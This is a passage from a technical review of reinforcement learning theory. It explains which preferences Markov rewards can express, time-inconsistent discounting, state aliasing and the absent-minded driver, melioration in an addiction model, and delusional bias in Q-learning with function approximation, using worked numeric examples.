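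The exponential case also depends on letting the discount factor vary. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider learners with a fixed γ below 1. They prove that no Markov reward can rank policies by the expected value of an increasing function of the return, unless that function is a straight line. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just put the best one first, because, they argue, a learner in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so its preferences among the others matter.

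### Discounts that vary with the state

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already argued that a fixed γ rules out preferences that are perfectly rational. His example is an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a high, a middle or a low path. It can jump down one path at a time but can't climb back up. He gives these utilities to some of its options:

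| Option | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the high path forever | 50 |
| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 |
| Stay on the low path forever | 100 |
| Start on the middle path and jump to the low one immediately | 80 |
| The same, but after one extra step on the middle path | 70 |
| Start on the high path and jump twice as soon as possible | 70 |
| The same, but after one extra step on the high path | 60 |

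Suppose γ is 0.9. An extra step on the middle path must then have a reward r such that r + 0.9 × 80 = 70, so r is −2. By the same reasoning, an extra step on the high path has a reward of −3. Staying on the middle path forever would therefore be worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, and staying on the high path −30. Both values are wrong, and they put the paths in the wrong order. Pitis shows that this reversal occurs for every fixed γ below 1.

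The utilities do fit if the high path has a discount factor of 0.5 and a reward of 25, and the middle path has a discount factor of 0.875 and a reward of 0. Staying on the high path is then worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and taking one extra step there before jumping is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60.

Pitis derives this kind of discounting from seven axioms. They apply to preferences between prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. Four of the axioms are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The other three are as follows:

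- The agent is indifferent between two policies if they lead to exactly the same behavior from its starting state.
- The agent is dynamically consistent. Its ranking of plans for what to do after an action is the same before it takes the action as just afterwards.
- Changes to a policy matter less and less the further in the future they occur, and their effect eventually vanishes.

The second of these produces the discount factor. Before an action, the agent has one utility function over what it might do next, and just after the action it has another. Dynamic consistency means that both functions rank all the possible plans, and all gambles between them, in the same way. They can therefore differ only in scale and zero point:

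U(s, a, then plan) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected utility of the plan from the next state)

The shift in the zero point is the reward R, and the change of scale is the discount factor Γ. The argument doesn't require Γ to be the same for every state and action. It can even be greater than 1 for some of them, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. The earlier proof that Q-learning converges relied on every update shrinking the largest error by a factor of γ, and an update with Γ above 1 can make an error larger. Pitis left convergence in this case to later work.

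He also shows that a fixed γ can always reproduce the best policy and its values. For any γ below 1, the reward

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ × (expected U\* of the next state)

does this, where U\* is utility under the best policy. In the cliff example, the best policy is to jump to the low path as soon as possible, and the learner will find it despite having the other paths in the wrong order. But writing down this reward requires knowing U\*, which is what the learner was supposed to find out. And a learner that is still far from the best policy may prefer the worse of two bad ones. Given how long Q-learning can take to converge, that could describe most of a learner's life.

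Pitis's axioms assume that preferences between prospects don't depend on how the agent reached its present state. To ensure this, he constructs the states from the preferences. Two histories belong to the same state only if they end in the same external situation and the agent ranks all future policies the same way after both. In the coin example, this would put a win of 9 and a win of 0 in different states. The construction can produce infinitely many states even if the environment has only a few.

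### Goals that no Markov reward can express

The same problem can arise without money or risk. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer who can get a learner to carry out a task only by choosing its rewards. One task is to always move in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction it is. If the state is the learner's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all others.

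Their simplest example shows why. It has two states, the learner can take action 1 or action 2 in each, and the task is to take different actions in the two states. The acceptable policies are "1 then 2" and "2 then 1". If both were optimal, both actions would be optimal in each state, so "1 then 1" and "2 then 2" would also be optimal, although they fail the task.

An expected-utility maximiser could have this goal by assigning a utility of 1 to histories with two different actions and 0 to the rest. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth condition, because which second action is better depends on the first. Adding the previous action to the state solves the problem, as a larger state did for the winnings.

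Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. For each setting, they generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. An algorithm then either found a reward that made exactly those policies optimal or established that none existed. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. More sets had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies only had to be nearly optimal and better than all the others.

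A single policy is much easier to express. Skalse and Abate note that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal, such as one that rewards the learner whenever it follows the policy. But to write down that reward, the designer must already know what the learner should do.

In other cases, a larger state doesn't help because the preferences don't maximise the expected value of any utility function. Suppose that a taxi company wants the highest average fare among routes whose average safety score is at least 0:

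| Route | Average fare | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 1 |

The company prefers A to B because B is not safe enough. If a coin toss decides between A and C, the average fare is 1.5 and the safety score is 0.5. If it decides between B and C, the average fare is 2.5 and the safety score is 0. Both mixtures are safe enough, so the company now prefers the one with B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that such constraints can also violate continuity. Skalse and Abate prove that when a learner has several rewards, a single Markov reward can produce the desired ranking of policies only if that ranking follows some weighted sum of those rewards.

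Whether such preferences are irrational is disputed. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that the reward hypothesis excludes goals that can't be compared. Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between an apple and a banana, but not to leave them unranked. Some philosophers think it is right to leave values like justice and mercy unranked. The paper also objects to independence, using a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that an 89 per cent chance of $1 million is replaced by an 89 per cent chance of nothing in both options. No utility function fits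 both preferences, so a perfect reward maximiser couldn't have them even if they are reasonable.

### Why only exponential discounting is consistent

In all these results, the agent judges a history in the same way at every moment. Hyperbolic discounting breaks this assumption. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone considering buying a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and enjoying the benefits at the step after that gives 30. The person can go home at any point before exercising, for a reward of 0. A reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + t).

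Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home. A naive chooser will therefore buy the membership and never use it, ending up with −1 instead of the 0 they would have had by doing nothing.

The reversal happens because the relative weight of the last two rewards changes. Before the purchase, the benefits have two-thirds of the weight of the effort (1/3 compared with 1/2). At the gym, they have only half (1/2 compared with 1). Exercising is worthwhile only if this ratio is more than 16/30, or about 0.53, so it is worthwhile when judged before the purchase but not when judged at the gym.

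*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) uses the same idea to prove that such a reversal is always possible if the ratio changes. Suppose an agent gives the later of two dates 0.5 times the weight of the earlier one when it judges at one time, and 0.7 times when it judges at another. If it can have a reward of 0.6 on the earlier date or 1 on the later date, it will prefer the earlier reward when the ratio is 0.5 and the later one when it is 0.7. Whenever the ratio changes, some reward like 0.6 lies between the old and new ratios, so a consistent agent must keep the ratio between every pair of dates the same while both are still ahead.

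If the weights depend only on delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that meets this condition, as Strotz had found. Waiting one step brings every future reward one step closer, and the ratios between the weights stay the same only if that multiplies every weight by the same number. Lattimore and Hutter's proof also covers random environments.

Lattimore and Hutter allow the agent's discounting to change with age, which permits more kinds of consistent agent. The weights on different dates can follow almost any pattern, as long as the agent keeps the same relative weights on the remaining dates as it ages. For example, an agent is consistent if it gives full weight to everything before some fixed date and none to anything later, or if it gives date t a weight of 1/t². At date 1, the second agent gives the next date a quarter of the weight of the present, while at date 10 it gives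 the next date about 83 per cent. It becomes much more patient with age but never regrets a plan, because it already weighted the later dates in the same proportions when it was younger.

An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead is inconsistent, and the results can be very bad. In an example by Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can take only one reward, which is worth 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after that, and so on. If the agent cares only about the current step and the next one, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 waits twice and takes the 3/4.

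Small inconsistencies do less damage. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's loss, judged by its initial weights, is at most the sum of the changes in its weights from each step to the next, plus an arbitrarily small allowance for the distant future. Rounding errors in a consistent set of weights therefore can't make an agent wait forever.

Inconsistent discounting also conflicts with Q-learning's update, which multiplies the value of the next state by γ. In the gym example, exercising is worth −1 at the gym but −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 before the purchase. No discount factor turns −1 into 2, so a single Q-value for exercising can't represent both values. Some learners come to discount hyperbolically, but they need more than an ordinary Q-table.

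### An equilibrium among successive selves

If an agent's preferences change over time, it is unclear which policy is best for it. One proposal, which develops Strotz's idea of consistent planning, treats the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. Each player chooses one action and has its own preferences about the future. The agent looks for a subgame perfect equilibrium, a policy that no player could improve, by its own preferences, by changing only its own action.

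When the number of steps is limited, the agent can find an equilibrium by working backwards. In the gym example, the later self will go home. The earlier self would therefore get −1 from buying the membership, so it doesn't buy and gets 0. This is better than the naive chooser's −1 but worse than the 1 that the earlier self could get by committing to exercise.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists even if the game never ends, provided that rewards in the distant future make almost no difference to any of the players. But there can be more than one, as with their agent that waited forever. In one equilibrium, it would take the reward at every odd step, so it takes 1/2 immediately. In the other, it would take the reward at every even step, so it waits once and takes 2/3, because it knows that it will not wait again. Lattimore and Hutter regard the lack of a clear way to choose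 between equilibria as another reason to build agents with consistent discounting.

Equilibria can also be hard to compute. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, study agents that discount exponentially at every moment, but with a γ that changes over time. One of their agents can have 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. With γ at 0.95, it plans to wait for the 110, but if its γ has fallen to 0.75 one step later, it will prefer the 100. They give a method for constructing an equilibrium, provided that γ converges and its limit isn't one of certain exceptional values. But they prove that deciding whether a given first action belongs to any equilibrium is EXPTIME-hard, meaning the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. For a constant γ, the time needed to find the best policy grows only polynomially.

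Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, adapt reinforcement learning to search for an equilibrium. Their method, backward policy iteration, starts at the last step and works towards the first. At each step it evaluates actions by the preferences of the self at that step, given what the later selves will do. It links the Q-values of different times with an adjusted rule, because the ordinary update doesn't hold. They derive a version that resembles Q-learning and apply it to choosing a portfolio for an investor who wants a high average return and a low variance. The designer specifies in advance how the agent's preferences will change, so the agent doesn't have to discover its own inconsistency. The method also needs a fixed final step to work back from.

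## Failure when the state leaves something out

The convergence theorems for Q-learning and SARSA assume that the learner can tell apart all the situations that matter, but often it can't. Two corridors may look the same to a robot, and a person deciding whether to have a drink may not consider how much she has drunk in the past month. State aliasing occurs when a learner treats situations as the same state even though they call for different actions or have different values. A learner that treats every situation as the same state may choose as though the future didn't matter, even with a discount factor close to 1.

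### Two rooms that look alike

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, show how much a single confusion can cost. Their example has two hidden states and two actions. One can picture the states as identical rooms side by side, and the actions as "go left" and "go right". The agent receives 10 each time it changes rooms and −10 each time it walks into a wall and stays where it is. These are the returns of several policies when γ is 0.9:

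| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| See which room it is and always change rooms | 100 |
| Alternate left and right without seeing the room | 80 at worst |
| Toss a coin at every step | 0 on average |
| Always go the same way | −80 at best |

A memoryless policy depends only on the present observation, which never changes here, so a memoryless agent that doesn't randomise always goes the same way. It changes rooms at most once and then walks into the wall forever. Larger rewards would widen every gap in the table, so the loss from confusing two states has no upper limit.

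When an agent can see the complete state, some deterministic policy is best from every state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan show that under aliasing, a memoryless agent may do better by choosing randomly, and may have no policy that is best for every observation. In the two rooms, tossing a coin beats both fixed choices. Alternating beats the coin, but the agent must remember its last move or count its steps. In another of their examples, making one action more likely raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another, so no memoryless policy is best for both.

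They also work out what Q-learning learns in such a world. If the learner explores in a fixed way, and its learning rates shrink as usual and never rise, its estimates still converge, but to the solution of

Q(x, a) = Σ P(s | x, a) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(x′ | s, a) max_b Q(x′, b) ]

Here x is what the learner observes, s is the hidden state, and P(s | x, a) is how often the world is in state s when the learner observes x and takes action a. Each estimate is therefore an average over the states that the learner can't tell apart, and how often each occurs depends on the learner's behavior.

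Suppose the learner in the two rooms goes left 95 per cent of the time. It is then usually already in the left room, so going left earns −9 on average and going right earns 9. The equation gives an estimate of 72 for going left and 90 for going right. A learner that acts on these estimates will start going right, but once it does so 95 per cent of the time, the two estimates swap. The estimate of 90 was also far too high a prediction of what would follow, because always going right has a return of −80 at best.

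Aliasing can damage the estimates even for situations that the learner identifies correctly. Suppose that two roads look different, but each leads to a junction and the learner can't tell the junctions apart. The junction after the first road always leads to a reward of 2, and the junction after the second leads to no reward. One-step temporal-difference learning corrects the estimate for each road using the estimate for "junction", so it gives both roads the same value. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan discuss a similar problem, taken from Sutton. Averaging the total reward of complete trials would give the right values if every trial ends. TD(λ) methods blend one-step corrections with longer ones. They would rank the first road higher, but for λ below 1 they would still not find the exact values.

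### The absent-minded driver

A chooser who confuses two situations may also struggle to keep to a plan. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver sitting in a bar and planning his way home by highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel (payoff 1). The two exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

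If he has to do the same thing at every junction, he should continue, because he then gets 1 instead of 0. But suppose he continues with probability p at each junction. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Tossing a coin at each junction gives him 1.25. The best value of p is 2/3, which gives him 4/3.

Randomising helps here because the driver can meet the same situation twice on one trip. If he tossed a coin once, in the bar, to decide between always exiting and always continuing, he would get only the average of 0 and 1. If he tosses a coin at each junction, he can continue at the first and exit at the second, which no fixed rule permits. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that if an agent never meets the same situation twice in a single run, some fixed strategy is at least as good as any random one.

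They find that a paradox arises when the driver reaches a junction. Suppose he has planned always to continue. He is equally likely to be at either junction, so exiting now seems to be worth 2 on average, twice as much as his plan. He therefore wants to change the plan, although his preferences are the same and he always knew he would reach a junction. The randomised plan has a similar problem. If he continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the second junction two-thirds as often as the first, so at a junction he should believe there is a 60 per cent chance that he is at the first. Given that belief, the best probability of continuing seems to be only 1/3.

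Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. The figure of 1/3 depends on assuming that a driver who changes his mind at one junction also changes what he does at the other. Suppose instead that he controls only his present choice and expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction. Exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first junction and 1 at the second, which averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he gains nothing by departing from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein also show that the best plan is consistent if the driver at each junction is a separate self who controls only the choice made there.

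A Q-learner in the driver's place can't settle on this plan. Its table has one row, with one estimate for exiting and one for continuing. Suppose it doesn't discount within the trip and chooses at random one time in ten. While it prefers to continue, almost half of its exits happen at the second junction, so its estimate for exiting moves toward 1.95 and its estimate for continuing toward 1.49. It therefore switches to exiting. It then rarely reaches the second junction, so the estimate for exiting falls toward 0.19 while the one for continuing moves toward 1. This makes it switch back, and it keeps alternating between two habits, neither of which is the best plan.

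Even if the learner were made to act with the best probabilities, its estimates would not keep it there. Q-learning would value exiting at 1.6 and continuing at 1.36, because after continuing at the first junction it looks up the value of "junction", which is lower than the value of being at the second one. Averaging the payoffs of complete trips would correct this and give 1.6 for both actions. But a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate would then have a tie, and nothing would make it continue exactly two-thirds of the time.

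### Why the discount factor can stop mattering

When a learner's table has only one row, the equation for what Q-learning learns becomes very simple. The learner's next observation is the same whatever it does, so

Q(a) = r̄(a) + γ max_b Q(b)

where r̄(a) is the average immediate reward for action a in the situations in which the learner takes it. The last term is the same for every action. Subtracting the equation for one action from the equation for another gives

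Q(a) − Q(b) = r̄(a) − r̄(b)

and γ has disappeared. In the two rooms, the estimates of 90 and 72 differ by 18, and so do the average rewards of 9 and −9. With γ at 0.99 the estimates would be 900 and 882, and with γ at 0 they would be 9 and −9. The choices would be the same in all three cases. A learner whose designer made it very patient therefore chooses like one that cares only about the next reward.

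The same is true of SARSA. Its future term is an average of the estimates, weighted by how often the learner takes each action, and this average is also the same for every action. This also holds for learners that choose actions with probabilities that depend on the differences between estimates, a common alternative to ε-greedy exploration.

The later effects of a choice still reach the learner as rewards, but by then the learner is doing something else, and it credits them to that later action. If going out tonight makes tomorrow's work less rewarding, a one-state learner records a low reward for working and no penalty for going out.

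The result holds only if every action leads to another choice in the same state and the learner updates its estimates using only the next step. The first condition isn't true for the driver, because exiting ends the trip. The second isn't true for TD(λ) with λ close to 1, which credits an action with rewards that come many steps later, so it could detect a delayed penalty even without distinguishing any states.

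### Matching and the addict's daily choice

In many experiments with repeated choices, people and animals follow what the psychologist Richard Herrnstein called the matching law. They divide their choices so that every option they choose yields the same average reward per choice. Herrnstein and his colleagues explained this by melioration, the tendency to shift choices toward whichever option currently yields more reward per choice. A meliorating chooser stops shifting when the averages are equal, even if a different division would yield more total reward.

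*Operant Matching as a Nash Equilibrium of an Intertemporal Game* (Loewenstein, Prelec and Seung, 2009) uses a model of addiction to show how large the difference can be. Each day a person either takes a drug (option 1) or doesn't (option 2). Let p be the share of recent days, say the last 30, on which she took it. Option 1 gives a reward of 0.9 − 0.7p and option 2 gives 0.5 − 0.2p. Both rewards fall as p rises because frequent use reduces the pleasure of the drug and of everything else.

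| Share of days with the drug (p) | Option 1 pays | Option 2 pays | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.475 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The drug gives a larger reward on the day whenever p is below 0.8. A person who compares only these rewards will therefore take it more and more often until p reaches 0.8, where both options give a reward of 0.34. The best fixed share is p = 0.2, which yields 0.52 a day.

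Suppose p is 0.2 and the person takes the drug on one extra day. She gains 0.30 on that day, but p is then higher by 1/30 for the next 30 days, which lowers her average reward by 0.01 a day, or 0.30 in total. The gain equals the loss, so she can't improve on this share. At p = 0.8, an extra day with the drug gains her nothing that day and loses her 0.60 over the following month. A one-state Q-learner never compares the gain with the later loss. The difference between its two estimates is the difference between the options' same-day rewards, so it moves toward the drug whenever p is below 0.8.

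Loewenstein and colleagues ask whether matching could be rational in some sense. Like Lattimore and Hutter, they treat each choice as a move by a separate self in a game, and they look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no self could gain by changing only its own strategy. Each self knows how rewards depend on past choices, but not what those choices were, and it cares only about its own immediate reward.

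They prove that the game has an equilibrium in which all the selves choose with the same probabilities, and that this equilibrium obeys the matching law. The second claim requires long-run averages to equal expected values, as they do in all the reward schedules that experimenters have used to study matching. In equilibrium, a self never chooses an option with a lower expected reward than another. The options that the selves do choose must therefore have the same expected reward, and so the same average reward per choice in the long run.

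The selves are like players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting but all would do better by cooperating. If every self chose the drug with probability 0.2, each would expect 0.52, but a single self could then get 0.76 by taking the drug. Unlike the selves in the gym example, these discount exponentially, with γ = 0, yet they still end up with less than they could all have had.

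The equilibrium is also a stricter prediction than the matching law. Someone who never takes the drug satisfies the matching law trivially, because she chooses only one option. But this is not an equilibrium, because a self could get 0.90 from the drug instead of 0.50. The same is true of someone who always plays the worse of two slot machines with fixed odds, since any self could do better by switching. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that people and animals settle on equilibria and not on other patterns that satisfy the law.

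The outcome changes if the selves have different goals or more information. If they still can't see past choices but value all future rewards as much as their own, p = 0.2 becomes an equilibrium. If they also see the state and discount exponentially, the equilibrium is the ordinary best policy, and choices usually follow a repeating cycle. For example, if only the previous day affects the rewards, alternating between the drug and abstaining gives rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 in turn. The average is 0.6, which is more than any fixed probability can achieve.

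Loewenstein and colleagues don't claim that people forget their past choices or ignore the future. A person may remember the past and care about the future but be unable to work out how one affects the other. In one experiment, rewards depended on the previous 40 choices between two options, so there were about a trillion possible states. Even someone who remembered all 40 choices couldn't learn a separate value for each possible sequence. Ignoring the state may then be a reasonable shortcut, because it loses little reward in many schedules, although it loses about a third in the addiction example.

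Melioration could also come from a mistaken belief that the world has only one state. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that this belief would explain why people shift toward the better-paying option, but not why they keep choosing the other one some of the time. Someone who believed each option had a fixed average reward should choose the better one every time. Steady mixing makes sense for a self that knows rewards depend on a state it can't see.

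### How actor-critic learning leads to matching

A Q-learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate can't hold its choices steady at 80 per cent. It takes the drug on nearly every day until the drug's estimate falls below the alternative's, and then switches. Actor-critic learning, another common model-free method, can hold a mixture. Its "critic" estimates the value V of each state, and its "actor" stores a separate tendency to choose each action. One prediction error updates both:

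r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If the error is positive, the learner becomes more likely to repeat the action it has just taken.

With only one state, V settles at the average reward per step, R̄, divided by 1 − γ. The prediction error is r − (1 − γ)V, which equals r − R̄. So the learner strengthens an action if its reward is above average and weakens it if its reward is below average. This is exactly melioration, and γ again has no effect. At p = 0.2 in the addiction example, taking the drug produces an average error of 0.76 − 0.52 = 0.24, so the learner takes it more often. The errors average zero for both options only when p reaches 0.8. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *The Actor-Critic Learning Is Behind the Matching Law*, likewise found that actor-critic learning settles into matching even when another division of choices would yield more reward.

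### Rules that get credit for good times

*Rules of Thumb Versus Dynamic Programming* (Lettau and Uhlig, 1999) describes a related error in agents that learn which rule of thumb to follow. The agents judge each rule by its average past payoff, even though some rules apply only in some circumstances, so a rule that applies only in good times looks better than it is.

Suppose good and bad months are equally common. A cautious rule, which the agent can follow in any month, is worth 12 in good months and 4 in bad ones, so it averages 8. A spending rule, which needs a high income, applies only in good months and is worth 10. The agent will choose the spending rule in good months because 10 is more than 8, although the cautious rule would have been worth 12. It would choose correctly if it kept separate averages for good and bad months. The rules may record the later effects of spending quite accurately,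 but the agent goes wrong because it compares averages from different circumstances.

Having a model of the world doesn't protect an agent if the model omits the same facts. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) studies agents that use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs over a set of models that excludes the true one. In two of its examples, the agent's own behavior produces the evidence that sustains a false belief. A worker doesn't realise that she is more likely to lose her job when new jobs are hard to find. She therefore tends to search in bad times, concludes that finding a job is always difficult, and accepts wages that are too low. An investor invests most when productivity is low, without knowing that the two are connected, and so comes to underestimate productivity and invests too little.

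### What a state can safely leave out

A state can leave some information out without harm, and an agent may not need states with the Markov property just to choose well. Hutter (2014) proves in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* that an agent can group histories into one state if they share the same optimal action values, even if the resulting states are not Markov.

One of Hutter's examples has four situations, which the agent groups into two states, "low" and "high". The agent has no real choice to make, so only the values matter. Let γ be 0.9. The state "low" contains two situations:

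- In the first, the reward is 0.24, and the next state is equally likely to be low or high.
- In the second, the reward is 0, and the next state is always high.

The state "low" isn't Markov, because what comes next depends on which of two situations the agent is in. But low has a value of 4.74 and high a value of 5.26, so the first situation is worth 0.24 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.74 and the second is worth 0.9 × 5.26, which is also 4.74. The second situation's better prospects exactly offset the first's immediate reward, so the agent loses nothing by treating them alike.

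The optimal action values within each group only need to be close. If they differ by at most ε, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, Hutter's method loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². With γ at 0.9 and differences of at most 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2, on a scale where the return can reach 10. Hutter also bounds the number of states any environment requires. With two actions, γ at 0.9 and an acceptable loss of 1, nine million states are enough, however complicated the environment is. But forming these states requires already knowing the optimal values, so the result shows that a good set of states exists without giving an easy way to find it.

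Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, extends this to Q-learning. Under the usual conditions on rewards, exploration and learning rates, the estimates converge to the true optimal values if those values depend only on the learner's state. This last condition is also necessary, because one number per state and action can't represent values that differ within a state. When it fails, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan's theorem still applies, so the estimates may converge, but not to the true optimal values.

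The proof follows the usual one for Markov states, except that the average effect of an update depends on the whole history, so the learner in effect applies a different update at each step. But all the updates move the estimates toward the same true values, so their order doesn't matter. When Majeed ran Q-learning on Hutter's four situations, its estimates converged to the right values. The proof requires the values within a state to be exactly equal, and Majeed leaves open what happens when they are only close.

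None of this helps the learners that failed earlier. The driver's two junctions can't share a state, because exiting is worth 0 at the first and 4 at the second. In the addiction example, a month of heavy use and a month of abstinence lead to very different rewards, so they can't share a state either. But a learner there might not need a full record of the last 30 days, which has about a billion possible values. A count of the days with the drug has only 31. The count isn't Markov, because whether it falls tomorrow depends on whether the drug was used on the day about to drop out of the record. Still, two records with the same count differ in value only because their days with the drug drop out at different times. If that difference in value is small, Hutter's result suggests that little is lost by using the count.

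An agent can learn the wrong action even when the situations it groups together share a best action. Hutter gives an example with a good situation and a bad one. Action α earns 1 in the good situation and 1/6 in the bad one, and always leads to the bad one. Action β earns 1/2 in the good situation and 0 in the bad one, and leads to either with equal probability. For an agent with γ at 0, α is better in both situations. But if the agent treats them as one state and tests each action by using it for a long time, it finds that α earns 1/6 per step and β earns 1/4, so it chooses β. The average for β is higher because it includes many more good situations, as with the rule that applied only in good months.

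A learner can't discover such errors just by checking whether its estimates agree with one another. Hutter notes that the values computed for a set of states always satisfy their own Bellman equations exactly, even if there is only one state. A one-state learner's prediction errors can therefore average zero while it makes terrible choices. To detect the problem, the learner would have to split a state in two and check whether the values of the two parts differ.

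### Adding memory

The obvious remedy is to include some of the past in the state. In the two rooms, remembering the last move is enough, because an agent that has just gone left must be in the left room. With this addition, the state is Markov and the theorem for Q-learning applies again.

Other problems require much more. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan describe methods that store recent observations, train a recurrent network to summarise the past, or calculate the probability of each hidden state. These methods usually rely on strong assumptions, such as a known number of hidden states, and can need a lot of data. What the agent learns about its actions is also wasted until it can estimate the hidden state well enough. Kim and Lee's AIQI avoids aliasing altogether by using its entire history, but it is only a theoretical ideal.

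Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, call such memory-based methods "notoriously expensive" and look instead for good policies that use chance and no memory. But *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Q-learning often does poorly at this task, while SARSA(λ), which like TD(λ) credits actions with rewards several steps later, often does very well.

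Many learners use an imperfect memory and apply Q-learning to it as if it were a complete state. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) proves that this converges, under suitable conditions, when the agent computes its state from past observations and actions. The gap between the result and the optimum depends on how much the agent's states merge histories with different values, so the paper recommends designing the memory to keep this error small.

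When the agent's state isn't Markov, a policy that changes over time can beat every fixed one, as alternating left and right does in the two rooms. In *Periodic Agent-State Based Q-Learning for POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024) use this fact to design a version of Q-learning that keeps a separate table for each step of a repeating cycle. They prove that it converges and give an upper bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one.

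## Failures that a complete state does not prevent

A learner can tell every situation apart and still choose badly. It may compute its values with a formula too simple to fit them all, it may stop trying an option after unlucky results, or its environment may react to its policy as well as to its actions. The convergence theorem for Q-learning rules out these problems by assuming that the learner keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state, that it never stops trying any of those actions, and that the environment is Markov.

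### Values that no single policy could earn

A video game has far too many states for a table, so practical learners use function approximation. They compute every Q-value from a formula or neural network with fewer adjustable numbers, called weights, than there are states. This limits which policies the learner can follow, because some combinations of actions don't have the highest values under any setting of the weights.

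Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, show how this limit can mislead Q-learning. Their example amounts to a trip along four stations, starting at station 1, without discounting. Continuing takes the learner to the next station, and continuing at station 4 pays 2 and ends the trip. Stopping pays 0.3 at station 1 and nothing elsewhere. It ends the trip, except that stopping at station 1 takes the learner straight to station 4 one time in ten. The learner always knows where it is, but it has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, for all its estimates:

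| Station | Estimate for stopping | Estimate for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w₂ | 0.8w₁ |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8w₁ |
| 3 | 0 | −w₁ |
| 4 | w₂ | −w₁ |

Continuing all the way would earn 2. But the learner continues at station 2 only if w₁ is positive and at station 3 only if w₁ is negative, so it can't do both. The best policy it can follow is to stop at station 1 and continue at station 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Weights of −2 and 0.5 produce this policy and give the right values for both choices.

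Q-learning doesn't stay at these weights. They give continuing at station 2 an estimated value of −1.6, but the update moves this estimate toward a target of 2, which is calculated as if the learner will also continue at stations 3 and 4. The learner can close the gap only by raising w₁, which lowers the estimates at stations 3 and 4 that the target depends on. If the learner explores by choosing each action half the time, the weights settle at about −0.235 and 0.279. At station 4 it then values continuing at 0.235 and stopping at 0.279, so it stops there and earns only 0.3.

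Lu and colleagues call this delusional bias. The update uses the value of a series of actions that no policy available to the learner could take together. When they leave out the updates for continuing at stations 2 and 3, Q-learning with the same formula finds the policy worth 0.5.

The bias can also reverse the effect of the discount factor. In another of their examples, a learner trained with γ = 1 ends up with a worse policy than one trained with γ = 0, even when both policies are evaluated with γ = 1. A designer who wants far-sighted behavior might therefore do better to train with a lower γ.

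Their remedy is to store each value together with the set of weights under which the learner could obtain it. In the example, continuing at station 2 is worth 2 only under weights that make the learner continue at station 3, so w₁ must be negative. When the algorithm computes the value of continuing at station 1 and then at station 2, it accepts only values that hold when w₁ is positive, so it discards the 2. It keeps several such sets of weights, because the best one can't be identified in advance, and finally picks the one with the highest value at the start. Here it finds the policy worth 0.5.

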